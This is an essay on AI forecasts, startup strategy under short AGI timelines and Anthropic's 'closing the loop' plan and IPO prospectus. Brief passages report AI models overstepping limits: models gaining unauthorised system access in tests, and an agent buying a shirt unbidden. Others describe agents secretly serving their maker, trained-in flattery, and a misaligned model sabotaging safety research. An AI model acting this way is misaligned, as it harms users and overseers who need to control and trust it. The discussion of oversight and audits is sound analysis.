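In October 2026 Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He scored groups of forecasters on quantities such as revenue and benchmark results. Superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) and the general public did worst. Experts on AI did better but still expected too little, while the leaders of AI companies expected slightly too much.

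Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's own forecasts were higher than most, but he too underestimated progress on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. He predicted a score of 32% by the end of the year, and models reached 94% in September.

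The forecasting errors for 2025 were more mixed. In a survey that Lifland and Kokotajlo cite, forecasters expected the best model to score 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of that year, but it scored 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. Much of the underestimation Todd found therefore comes from revenue and from the rapid progress of 2026.

His result gives planners good reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress on benchmarks and sales. It is less informative about when AGI will arrive, because none of the forecasts he could score were about AGI itself. Someone could have underestimated FrontierMath scores by 60 points and still be right that AI won't be able to run a company for another ten years. His result also comes from a single eighteen-month period of unusually fast progress, in which anyone who habitually guessed high would have scored well.

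## Advice to founders: plan the company for AGI in two years

A founder who takes these forecasts seriously has to choose a product, hire people and find customers long before anyone knows whether the forecasts are right. Jordan Fisher spoke about this problem to would-be founders on 17 June 2025 at the AI Startup School run by Y Combinator, which invests in and trains young start-ups. Fisher had founded the start-up Standard AI and by then led an alignment research team at Anthropic. In *Providence To San Francisco*, Kumar (2026) recalls about 2,500 invited students in a warehouse on a San Francisco pier, where Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella also spoke.

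In the recording that Y Combinator released that October as *Ask These Questions Before Starting An AI Startup* (2025), Fisher began by saying that he was probably more confused than he had ever been. Earlier in his career he had done well by predicting where technology was going. Now, according to a summary of the talk, *Every AI Founder Should Be Asking These Questions* (2025), he could see about three weeks ahead, so he offered the students questions and few predictions. His one firm piece of advice was to plan the company as if AGI would arrive in two years. Summify's automatic summary of the recording gives his forecast as two to three years, so the plan uses the early end of his range. Two years from the talk is June 2027, six months from now.

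### Six months ahead or two years

The usual advice to founders is to plan for the models expected in six months. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, repeated it in an interview that Versolexis transcribed. He tells founders to look for things the model does badly today, because it will soon do them well. A product takes months to build, so one that fits today's model may be out of date by the time it launches.

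Altman had given similar advice without a date. In April 2024, on the 20VC podcast episode *Sam Altman & Brad Lightcap @ OpenAI*, he described two ways to build on AI. A start-up can assume that the models won't improve and build small additions around them, or it can assume that they will keep improving at the same pace. He thought 95% of people should bet on improvement, but many start-ups had not. "We're going to steamroll you," he told them. In November 2024, in 20VC's *Sam Altman on The Trajectory of Model Capability Improvements*, he warned against products that patch a weakness OpenAI intends to fix. He preferred products for particular fields, such as tutoring, law, medicine and engineering design. A founder can apply this advice by asking whether a much better model would make the product more useful or unnecessary. Altman has a commercial interest in the advice, since start-ups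 that follow it are good customers for OpenAI's next model.

Fisher pointed out that everyone else gets the better model too, including the start-up's customers and its established rivals. A product can pass Altman's test and still fail for this reason, as could happen to a start-up that checks contracts for law firms.

| What the founder assumes | What she does |
|---|---|
| Models stay as they are | Writes extra checks for the clauses that today's model misses |
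| Models improve over six months | Prepares a feature that works badly now and should work with the next model |
| AGI arrives in two years | Asks what a law firm would still pay for if its own agents could write a contract checker |

Planning two years ahead harms a company if it leads the founder to neglect what sells now. Sarah Guo, whose venture firm Conviction invests in AI start-ups, argued in the same year that copilots, which assist a person who stays in charge, were underrated. In *State of Startups and AI 2025*, Guo (2025) advised founders in many fields to begin with a copilot and automate more as the models improved. Her advice conflicts less with Fisher's than it seems to. Fisher wanted founders to plan at least a little for AGI in every part of the business, and a founder can sell a copilot this year while asking Fisher's questions about two years from now.

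### Whether to start a company at all

Fisher told the students, "This might be the last company you build." His argument was about power as much as profit. Today anyone with capital needs workers, who can refuse to build something they think is wrong. Once AGI can do the work, he reasoned, owners will no longer need workers' consent, and capital can grow without workers. On this view, people without capital may have only a few more years to start a company that matters.

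That is a reason to start soon, but also to choose carefully what to start. Fisher distinguished founders who want fast revenue and a quick sale from those who want a company that lasts through the arrival of AGI. The first group may not need a lasting advantage, but a buyer who shares Fisher's expectation of AGI in two years will pay little for a product that AGI could reproduce. He urged both groups to consider what society needs as well as what people want.

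Fisher would be wrong about the closing window if people without capital kept founding successful companies after AI could do most of the work. This is quite possible, because a founder who pays fewer salaries needs less money from investors. At the 2026 Startup School, Altman, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Garry Tan of Y Combinator all said that there had never been a better time to start a company, according to the law firm Fredrikson. All three gain when more people start companies, since Huang sells chips, Altman sells models and Tan's firm takes stakes in start-ups. Fredrikson mainly criticized the event for drawing lessons only from founders who had succeeded.

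The same account also reports that about one in four of the people its author spoke to were working on some version of a "secure sandbox for AI", a closed environment in which agents can run without doing damage. When software is cheap to build, many founders can act on the same idea at once. This idea is also risky by Altman's test, because the AI laboratories need good sandboxes themselves and may include them with their models.

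### Whether customers will write their own software

Start-ups have often relied on large companies being slow to adopt new kinds of tools. If a bank takes two years to do so, a young firm has time to establish itself. Fisher expected large companies to have strong agents of their own, which would help them choose and install products faster. The agents might also let them stop buying products, because an employee could describe the tool she needed and an agent would write it.

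He thought software could become a commodity that nobody pays much for, or cheap ordinary software could raise the standard so that customers paid only for exceptional products. He also considered software that an AI writes on demand for one user, including the parts that change a company's database, but he didn't think the models of 2025 were reliable enough for that.

This means slow customers won't protect a founder for long. She should ask whether one competent employee with a coding agent could reproduce her product, and focus on whatever that employee couldn't reproduce. She should also take established software companies seriously. Fisher thought that adding AI to an existing product might beat building a new one in some industries, because the older company already has the customers. His worry about software sales would prove mistaken if companies had excellent coding agents and still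 renewed their software subscriptions.

Two large rewrites in 2026 give an idea of how fast and cheap writing code has become. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner described moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. One engineer supervising Claude rewrote the project's roughly 535,000 lines of code in 11 days. GitHub, the code-hosting company, rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. According to Engineer's Codex's *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), one engineer did most of this with a team supporting him. He put the AI bill at about $120,000, or 15 cents a line, and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

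Sumner and GitHub each started from a working program that they owned and understood, rather than replacing software they had been buying. They could compare the new version's behaviour with the old, and AI is most advanced at this sort of easily checked work. A hospital replacing its payroll system would have no access to the supplier's code. It would have to work out the rules, move its records, answer for mistakes and update the program whenever tax law changed. Cheaper coding reduces only part of that cost, and it also lets the payroll supplier improve its product for less.

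Most of the evidence suggests that customers are buying AI rather than building it. Guo found that conservative industries with little technology of their own were adopting AI fastest, by buying it from start-ups. Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, had well over $70 million in annual recurring revenue after two years. OpenEvidence, a search tool for medical research, reached a third of American doctors every week. Conviction has invested in both companies, so they are not random examples. StationLM's *Understanding the AI Wave with 8VC's Alex Kolicich & Jack Moshkovich* summarises a podcast in which two investors at 8VC, another venture firm, explained the pattern. They said that large companies lack AI expertise, so suppliers send engineers to work inside them. AI products for particular industries were growing 3.6 times as fast as older subscription software.

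On 30 October 2025, three weeks after releasing Fisher's talk, Y Combinator put out a more comforting video for founders, "Good News For Startups: Enterprise Is Bad At AI", according to Summify's list of its releases. In Mixergy's *Garry Tan*, Tan says buyers used to accept vaguely that they should replace their software, but now they see a demonstration and ask when the start-up can begin. If his experience is typical, Fisher was right that buyers would become quicker, but so far they seem to be using that speed to buy from start-ups.

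Investors were less confident that this would last, and shares in software companies fell in early 2026. According to Stellar Moments' summary of a podcast from that period, a new security product from Anthropic took $20 billion off the value of cybersecurity companies in one day. Investors were also reacting to a Citrini Research report called "2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". Neither the product launch nor the report showed that customers had cancelled their subscriptions.

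Share prices depend on profits expected many years ahead, so they can fall long before sales do, or for no good reason. The drop in cybersecurity shares fits Altman's warning better than Fisher's question about customers, because the new competitor was an AI laboratory. The difference matters to a start-up founder because she can still sell help to customers who build for themselves, but she may have nothing left to sell if a laboratory includes her product with its model.

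### Small teams and shrinking companies

Fisher also asked whether a team that starts small and relies on AI from the beginning will beat an established company that cuts its staff. The new team has no old procedures to remove. *A return to two-pizza culture* (2026), a post on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's technology chief, argues that growth slows a company because teams come to depend on one another. A team that used to handle a problem alone must get several others to agree before it writes any code. Dismissing half of the staff doesn't remove those dependencies. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, similarly argues for "Tiny Teams" with fewer people and more AI, because trust and communication between people now limit the work.

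A founder who accepts this will try to automate a job before hiring for it. She should also expect to reorganise often, because Fisher thought what counts as an "AI-native" team would change quickly. Working habits that suit the tools of 2025 may be a handicap by 2027. If established companies can shrink, work as fast as the newcomers and keep their customers, the newcomers lose their advantage.

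Advocates of small teams usually cite revenue per employee. Tan told Mixergy that Y Combinator companies with 10 to 20 people were reaching $10 million to $20 million in revenue, or roughly $1 million a person. Guo says Cursor, an AI code editor, went from $1 million to $100 million in annual recurring revenue in 12 months and began with no salespeople.

These figures make small companies look more productive than they are. An AI start-up pays model suppliers for work that an older company would pay employees to do, and that spending doesn't appear in the headcount. If ten people bring in $10 million and spend half of it on AI models, the company has $500,000 per person left for everything else. The examples also come from investors describing their successes, who don't say how many small teams earned little.

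Revenue per employee can mean little, as an extreme case reported by SaaStr shows. A two-person company reached $1.8 billion in revenue from GLP-1 weight-loss drugs with the help of AI-powered marketing. SaaStr adds that the company did "everything your compliance team would flag in 30 seconds". Its revenue per person was $900 million, but revenue from selling drugs has to cover the cost of the drugs.

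An established company can work this way too. GitHub had many employees, and it gave most of its rewrite, a very large project, to one engineer. If other large companies can do the same without dismissing anyone, a start-up's small size will be a weaker advantage than its founders hope.

### How a user can trust an agent

A user can check the result when an agent works for five minutes, but she can't review every step of several days' work, and the agent may have sent messages or spent money in the meantime. Fisher argued that this gives companies a commercial reason to work on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue what people intend, because customers won't pay for long-running agents that pursue something else. Guo had noticed a similar pattern in products already on sale, where people accept far fewer mistakes from AI when they have to wait longer for the answer.

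Users have to trust the company behind an agent as well as the model, since the company can also change what the agent does. Fisher wondered how a user could know that an agent wasn't secretly working for its maker. In a large company, an employee told to build such an agent may object or tell a journalist. A start-up with three people and many agents has almost nobody who could do either, and one person could alter the product without anyone noticing. So the small team that Fisher's other question seems to favour is harder for a customer to trust. The two-person drug seller illustrates the danger, although its problem was marketing.

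Even an honest company has to decide what serving the user means. Fisher pointed out that almost anyone, asked to choose in principle, would want an assistant that never flatters them. The same people may still respond well to flattery in the moment. A company that measures only whether users come back could train its agent to behave in ways those users would have rejected in advance.

As a remedy, he proposed that a company make binding commitments about its conduct and let a neutral AI auditor examine its records continually. If the company passed, the auditor would delete what it had seen, so the company would have less to fear than from a human inspector, who can't forget a trade secret. The practical advice for founders is to make proof of good conduct part of the product while the company is still small. That effort would be wasted if customers were content with a well-known brand or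 an ordinary contract and wouldn't pay more for an audited agent.

Part of this idea became practical within 14 months. In August 2026 the auditing organisation AVERI tested Google's Gemini, without access to the model's weights, on questions that Google never saw. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains that the method relies on encryption and on hardware attestation, in which a computer proves what software it is running. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers. It gave Google a confidential report and published no safety score. The method still requires some trust in Google.

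The pilot showed that an auditor and a company can keep secrets from each other. But it tested a model rather than a company's conduct, which is what Fisher wanted to audit. A customer who reads about the pilot also doesn't learn how Gemini scored, and a three-person start-up might struggle to arrange a test like AVERI and Google's.

Everyday disputes over agents are no easier to resolve. An August article in Fortune (2026) gives the example of an agent that buys a shirt after its user told it only to find one. The retailer can prove that the order came through the user's account, the agent's provider has a record of the user's instruction, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task. In July 2026 the American senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, which defines a "custodial user agent" that a user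 authorises to act for them. Such a definition could help a court decide what the agent owed its user, but someone would still have to connect the records.

*AI Agents are not ready*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, argues that people already assume an agent will act in their interest, keep their information confidential and report honestly, as they would expect of a lawyer. Consumer Reports' *Engineering "Loyalty By Design" In Agentic Systems* counts the company that operates the agent as part of the system a user has to trust, as Fisher did. Stanford HAI observes that an agent becomes more useful as it gains access to more of a person's data. The most useful agents can therefore do the most harm if they are disloyal. Anthropic describes getting agents to pursue what users want as one of the harder unsolved problems in building them. Fisher chose a real gap in the market, though nobody has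 yet shown that a start-up can fill it.

### Which problems stay hard

If a future model can reproduce a start-up's product from a prompt, the founder needs an advantage that the model can't reproduce. Fisher suggested working on problems that would remain difficult after AGI, such as energy, infrastructure, robotics and chip manufacturing. He thought private data was worth less than it used to be, because general models had absorbed so much public knowledge. The exceptions were industries whose knowledge had never reached the internet. He named TSMC, which makes advanced chips, and ASML, which makes the machines that print them, and no language model of 2025 contained enough information to build a leading chip factory.

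Guo recommended similar fields for a similar reason. The answers to problems in robotics, biology and materials science are not in Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages that AI developers use for training. Someone has to collect the data, often by doing experiments.

Fisher also saw some advantages that might last a year or two, such as skill in adapting models to a task or in sending easy questions to small, cheap models. The second loses its value sooner when model prices fall. Guo reported that in about 18 months the price of GPT-4 fell from $30 to $2 per million tokens, the units of text that models process. A product that halved a customer's bill by sending easy questions to cheaper models would have saved $15 per million tokens at the first price and $1 at the second. To save the same amount at the lower price, the customer would have had to use 15 times as many tokens.

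The advice to work on hard physical problems is difficult to reconcile with a two-year plan. A founder who began in June 2025 would be unlikely to have a chip factory running by June 2027. She could reasonably want to have one partly built when AGI arrived, if she expected factories to be scarce by then and software plentiful. But she would need investors willing to wait, and most of the students in Fisher's audience had neither TSMC's capital nor its trade secrets.

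The advice also assumes that AI will remain weak at physical work for some time after AGI. Cotra thinks AI could become quick to learn physical skills within about a year of matching human researchers, in which case hard problems would protect a company only briefly. Fisher's choice of problems will look very good if factories and laboratories still need years of human trial and error after AI has taken over office work.

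### Sequoia's AGI, which start-ups can sell

In early 2026, Sequoia declared that AGI had arrived, in effect telling founders that they could stop waiting for it. Its essay *2026* defines AGI as "the ability to figure things out". By this definition, a system needs knowledge from its initial training, the ability to reason, and the ability to keep trying until it finds an answer. Sequoia thought coding agents had gained this last ability only in the previous few weeks.

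In the essay's example, a founder asks an AI agent to find someone to manage relations with software developers. The agent searches job titles, finds them uninformative and turns to videos of conference talks. It then checks which speakers have a real following and which may be ready to leave their jobs. After 31 minutes it has one name and a draft email, but the essay doesn't say whether that person took the job.

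Sequoia expects AI products to change from the "talkers" of 2023 and 2024 to "doers" in 2026 and 2027. So it advises founders to find work in their field that requires persistence, make an agent do it reliably and charge for the result. Much of the reliability comes from the harness, the software around a model that manages its memory and tools. Sequoia admits that agents still invent facts, lose track of what they are doing and sometimes pursue the wrong course with confidence. It estimated that they could work reliably for about 30 minutes.

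That figure makes the announcement much less dramatic. Sequoia extrapolated a doubling every seven months and expected agents to complete a full day's work reliably by 2028 and a year's work by 2034. An AGI that can't be relied on for an afternoon wouldn't threaten most of the companies Fisher was worried about. From the same starting point, METR's faster doubling time of 131 days gives a full day in June 2027, when Fisher's two years end, and a full year in spring 2030. Even on the faster trend, then, agents wouldn't be reliable enough by Fisher's date, on Sequoia's own measure, to be the AGI he asked founders to plan for.

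Sequoia's emphasis on harnesses is also in tension with Altman's advice. The essay describes a harness as a way around models' known limitations, and Altman had told founders not to build products that make up for weaknesses OpenAI plans to fix. Guo's account of Cursor suggests which parts of a harness might last. Cursor gathers the relevant parts of a customer's code, chooses among several models and presents changes in a form that programmers can check quickly. A better model may make some of the memory management unnecessary, but it will still need the customer's files and approval.

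### Start-ups in the way of new models

Altman's threat to steamroll start-ups has come true for at least one kind of product. By 2025 Guo was telling founders not to build a general-purpose text box, because OpenAI had already won that market. She didn't think the laboratories could win every market, and cited OpenAI's agreement to buy Windsurf, a coding start-up, for $3 billion. The purchase later fell through, but OpenAI would hardly have offered so much if it had expected its next model to make Windsurf worthless.

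Coding is a severe test for start-ups because the laboratories care about it so much. Anthropic sells Claude Code in direct competition with start-ups that build on its models. In February 2026 Cherny predicted that Claude would write all the code at many other companies by the end of the year (Fortune, 2026), which is now less than four weeks away. Cursor still grew a hundredfold in a year in this market, and Guo put its value at $14 billion or $15 billion while critics were calling it a wrapper around other companies' models.

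Nobody has a good count of the start-ups that a model release has destroyed. Young companies usually fail for several reasons, and a founder who ran out of money may blame OpenAI instead. Start-ups that quietly changed their product are even harder to find. Founders can learn more by checking, after each major release, whether a surviving start-up's customers use its product more or have begun to use the model directly.

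## Anthropic: a forecast used as a business strategy

Anthropic, which competes with many of the start-ups Fisher was advising, had begun to plan around short timelines well before his talk. In spring 2023 it was raising $300 million at a valuation of $4.1 billion, and the news site TechCrunch obtained the slides it was showing investors. As AIwire (2023) reported, Anthropic told them that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

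### The 2023 pitch

The plan was expensive for a company with little revenue. Anthropic hoped to raise as much as $5 billion over two years and to enter more than a dozen industries, according to Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*. It planned to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model provisionally called "Claude-Next", intended to be ten times as capable as the strongest AI of the day. Future Timeline's *Anthropic’s $5B, 4-year plan to take on OpenAI* includes an estimate that training would take about 10^25 arithmetic operations. Anthropic told investors that such models "could begin to automate large portions of the economy". Newcomer, a newsletter whose author also obtained the slides, reported a forecast that within three years Anthropic could provide a personal tutor, coach or therapist for anyone in the world.

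Most of these promises are hard to check, because there is no agreed way to tell when one model is ten times as capable as another. The claim about 2025 and 2026 is easier to test. It also gave investors a reason to hurry, because it implied that they had to invest while the models were still weak, and that waiting until 2027 to see which laboratory was ahead would be too late.

The argument holds only if some process turns a lead into a larger lead. Sales of the best model might pay for the next training run, or the model might help to build its successor. Rivals can weaken both processes by winning over customers and hiring away researchers. Investors were still persuaded. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the total Anthropic had raised by October 2026 at $141 billion, about 28 times what it sought in the 2023 plan.

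### A date for powerful AI

In March 2025, two years after the pitch, Anthropic put a date on its expectations in its AI policy advice to the White House's science office, writing that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research compared this submission with related documents and found that the wording varied. In a blog post about the submission, the company wrote that "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, and attributed this to an essay by Dario Amodei. Amodei had written only that it could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer.

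Only the "we expect" version can turn out wrong in 2027. The submission also contains a firmer statement with a later deadline, that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. Greenblatt thinks those words imply a probability of perhaps 80%.

Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held roughly this view. Greenblatt knew of nobody at Anthropic besides Clark and Amodei who expected powerful AI so soon, though he thought many of their colleagues expected it only somewhat later.

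In March 2025 Amodei also predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within a year. Greenblatt judged that the 90% forecast had failed. He also considered the share of code written by AI a poor measure, because AI can write most of the lines in a program without making its programmers much more productive. Anthropic's staff estimated in autumn 2025 that Claude made them 20% to 40% faster, although it was probably already writing most of the code they kept.

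### Milestones for the forecast

In November 2025 Greenblatt worked out what would have to happen in 2026 for powerful AI to finish training at the start of March 2027. Anthropic had published almost no intermediate forecasts, so he borrowed the order of events from *AI 2027*. He judged that AI in October 2025 had reached the level the scenario gave for June 2025. In the scenario, the equivalent of powerful AI arrives 27 months after that point. Anthropic's date left 17 months, so each stage would have to take about 60% as long as in the scenario.

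He put the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. His main reason was that METR's trend pointed to a time horizon of only 16 hours by the end of 2026, whereas Anthropic's date required AI to do practically all research engineering by then. He also thought that making engineers ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. Finally, he thought powerful AI might arrive one to four years after engineering was automated. In many fields, AI has needed more than a year to go from beating decent professionals to beating all of them.

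The counter-argument he found most persuasive was that AI could barely work as a software agent 18 months earlier, so there was little history to draw a trend from. He therefore gave a 15% chance that engineers at AI companies would become more than ten times as fast by the end of 2026.

Greenblatt said in advance that he would raise the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 to about 15%, and put his median estimate for its arrival at the start of 2031, if by June 2026 AI made research engineers at least three times as fast and usually completed tasks of several weeks. He expected that in 2026 AI would make engineers 1.75 times as fast and complete tasks of nearly a day. If that happened, he thought Anthropic should admit that its forecast was wrong.

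### The milestones in December 2026

Greenblatt's milestones combine how much AI speeds up research engineers, who build and run the software for AI experiments, with the length of the tasks AI can usually complete. Task length is the time a competent engineer at the company would need without special knowledge of the task.

| Due | Milestone | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Engineers 1.3 times as fast | About right: staff estimated 1.2 to 1.4 times |
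| March 2026 | Engineers 1.8 times as fast; AI usually completes a day's task | Met, or close to it |
| June 2026 | Engineers almost 3 times as fast; AI usually completes a two-week task | Speed met on staff estimates; task length unmet |
| September 2026 | Engineers 5 times as fast; AI usually completes tasks of many months | Speed met on staff estimates; task length unmet |
| October or November 2026 | AI usually completes huge software projects that are easy to check | Largely met |
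| December 2026 | AI does all or virtually all research engineering | Unmet, with 26 days left |
| February 2027 | AI does all or virtually all AI research | Not yet due |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI | Not yet due |

The speed-ups in the table depend heavily on Anthropic employees' estimates of their own. They estimated a speed-up of 4 times with Mythos, which they had used since February, and informally about 12 times by the autumn. Kokotajlo's estimate in August was only 2 times. Greenblatt's method of converting engineering speed into overall progress favours the higher figures. Lifland and colleagues calculated in November that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, and by Greenblatt's method that would take engineers working ten times as fast. The inference is loose, because AI may also have sped up other parts of research, in which case a smaller gain for engineers would explain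 the same overall progress.

The tasks AI can complete have been much shorter than forecast. Greenblatt estimates that AI's time horizon on an AI company's own tasks is half the one METR measures, so a two-week task (80 working hours) corresponds to a METR horizon of 160 hours. In July, the best models often completed tasks of 12 to 24 hours. If the METR horizon grew from 12 hours in February 2026 at the faster of METR's trends, it would reach 160 hours around June 2027, a year later than forecast.

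OpenAI's figures for October suggest a similar gap. One of Greenblatt's examples for June was building efficient software to serve a large model on an Amazon chip. OpenAI's agents succeeded only a quarter of the time at much smaller jobs of this kind.

The milestone for large, easily checked projects has fared much better. Greenblatt's example was rebuilding the Rust compiler in another programming language. The 11-day rewrite of Bun was similar, though an engineer supervised it.

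The best public evidence on Greenblatt's December milestone is Anthropic's own account of Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company wrote that the model did not seem close to replacing all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The milestone covers only the engineers, so it is easier to reach, and an unreleased model may be closer to it. Measurement has also become less reliable. Greenblatt had warned that METR's tasks might be too easy to be informative by now, and Kinniment and colleagues reported in November that the relevant capabilities were getting harder to measure.

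Progress has so far been slower than Anthropic forecast but faster than Greenblatt did. For Anthropic's forecast to be on schedule, AI would have to be able to work alone for weeks or months by now, and there is no public sign that it can. Greenblatt expected the March row of the table to describe December 2026, and he expected AI companies' annualised revenue to reach about $100 billion by May 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic passed that figure in July 2026. Greenblatt had planned to move his dates earlier in a case like this, and thought Anthropic should probably move its dates later.

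### The prospectus

Anthropic gave a fuller account of its strategy in the S-1 it published on 26 October 2026 for its sale of shares. The central idea is "closing the loop", which the company had explained that June in *When AI builds itself*. At the time, its agents could run code and delegate hours of work to other agents, and its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. Once the loop closed, agents would build and train models themselves, and each version of Claude could improve the next. The company wrote that this was not inevitable, and its chart of past and future stages dated the last one "20XX?".

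By Mowshowitz's reading, closing the loop is the core of the business plan in the prospectus, and Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. In 2023 the company offered investors a share in a lead that nobody could overtake, and three years later it warned them of what would happen if another laboratory got such a lead. The reasoning is much the same, but Anthropic now identifies the process that would make a lead grow and presents that process as a danger to its own business.

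Closing the loop is also the process Anthropic considers most dangerous. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted more than 90 pages of risk factors in the company's IPO filing, about a third of the document. They run to roughly 70,000 words, compared with fewer than 16,000 in the filing for Meta's share sale. Anthropic acknowledges that its success depends largely on building the best models, and that their abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. It also discloses that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

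*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. A misaligned model could therefore damage the work meant to detect it, or introduce flaws into the training of its successors. Anthropic adds that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophe.

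Readers disagree about how frank the prospectus is. Nolan calls its risk factors perhaps the wildest ever from a company trying to go public. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic plays the danger down, mentions extinction only briefly and tries to sound like a normal company. Both can be right, since the prospectus is extreme compared with other companies' filings but still milder than Amodei's own estimate, which Nolan also reports, of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity.

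Anthropic changed one of its warnings twice in the next fifteen days. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for adding safeguards as AI becomes more capable, sets a threshold at which AI has helped double the pace of progress. Zinner compared the three versions of the warning.

| Date of filing | On noticing an acceleration | On the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Anthropic may notice one only after it has happened | No current model exceeds it |
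| 2 November | This has already happened in the past | Anthropic "may imminently meet" it |
| 10 November | As on 2 November | Anthropic has met it |

The company based the final judgement on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models, rather than on what current models have done. This is defensible because a benchmark can show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waits for the benchmark adds its safeguards late. But outsiders cannot check the forecast, because Anthropic had METR remove its predictions for future models from METR's published assessment. The company has not told investors which models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when.

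METR's work makes the judgement plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. Anthropic had publicly put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Zinner adds that METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report, though most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. The policy also requires that AI, not just extra staff or chips, plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

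The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) reports from the 2 November filing that Anthropic does not intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely by itself without effective human oversight, even if that becomes technically possible. The company was considering a policy change to guarantee human control.

This commitment conflicts with the warning about rivals if oversight slows research. A laboratory without that oversight would then improve its models faster, and by Anthropic's own account the slower laboratory loses. Anthropic's answer is a joint slowdown. Fortune (2026) reported that in June the company supported a pause in development, but only if several well-funded laboratories in several countries stopped on the same terms. Mowshowitz finds the same position in the prospectus. Anthropic's forecast thus gives it reason to want a pause but also to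 avoid pausing alone.

### The share sale

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above its earlier range of $70 to $78 (Ingram, *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down*, 2026). It offered 980 million shares, worth about $81 billion at that price. The shares rose 17% on 19 November, the first day of trading, and valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). They fell below $83 within a week (Thomas Terrats, *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, Fortune, 2026). By 4 December they had recovered to around $120, about 45% above the offer price, according to another Fortune article.

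At the offer price, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, about 365 times its 2023 valuation. The early investors' gain was smaller because Anthropic had since issued many new shares, but it was still very large. They earned it before any laboratory had built powerful AI. The investment could succeed without the forecast being right, because it was enough that AI became very useful by 2026 and that Anthropic was among the leaders.

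New shareholders who think closing the loop is a mistake can sell their shares, but they have little power to change the strategy. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that a special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A trust of people with no financial interest in the company generally elects a majority of the board, though Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

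### Whether anyone can catch the leaders

The 2023 prediction can now be partly tested. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and of SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI. It added that the lead might not last, particularly because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own expansion.

The lead did prove fleeting, and it changed hands often enough in 2026 to show that a leader could still be overtaken. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter, when people disliked several new Claude models and were impressed by GPT-6 Astra. In late October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) that a Google model now ranked first. Two weeks later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra on the Remote Labor Index.

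Anthropic itself no longer expected to stay out of its rivals' reach. *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) reports that when the company widened access to Mythos on 2 June for organisations that run critical systems, it said that many other AI companies might have models of that class within 6 to 12 months. That period began three days ago and ends in June 2027, so on that estimate Anthropic has a lead of at most one year.

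The prediction is more accurate if it was about a group. Anthropic wrote of "companies" in the plural, and may have meant that a few laboratories would leave everyone else behind. The strongest public models still come from only three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from Chinese laboratories and are some months behind.

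A gap of several months matters more when the leaders are moving faster. If they progress at twice their old pace, a laboratory six months behind is missing what used to be a year of improvement. It may also lack the AI systems that its rivals used to do research during those months. But customers who are content with last spring's abilities can get them cheaply from an open model, which limits what the leaders can charge for anything but their newest models.

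It is too early for a final judgment, because the "subsequent cycles" in the 2023 pitch start in 2027. The prediction would look much better if one laboratory automated its own AI research and its lead then grew with each new model. METR's figure for acceleration is higher for Anthropic alone than for all developers together. This may be an early sign of such a lead, though METR also offers more mundane explanations for the difference.

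### Whether short forecasts are sales talk

Anthropic stood to gain from nearly all of these statements. The 2023 slides and the prospectus were both meant to raise money. A forecast that the decisive years are close also helps recruitment, because researchers who believe it have a reason to join now instead of in five years. IT之家 mentions sceptics who regard a prospectus as partly promotion and think a hint of self-improving AI in one may be only a sales pitch.

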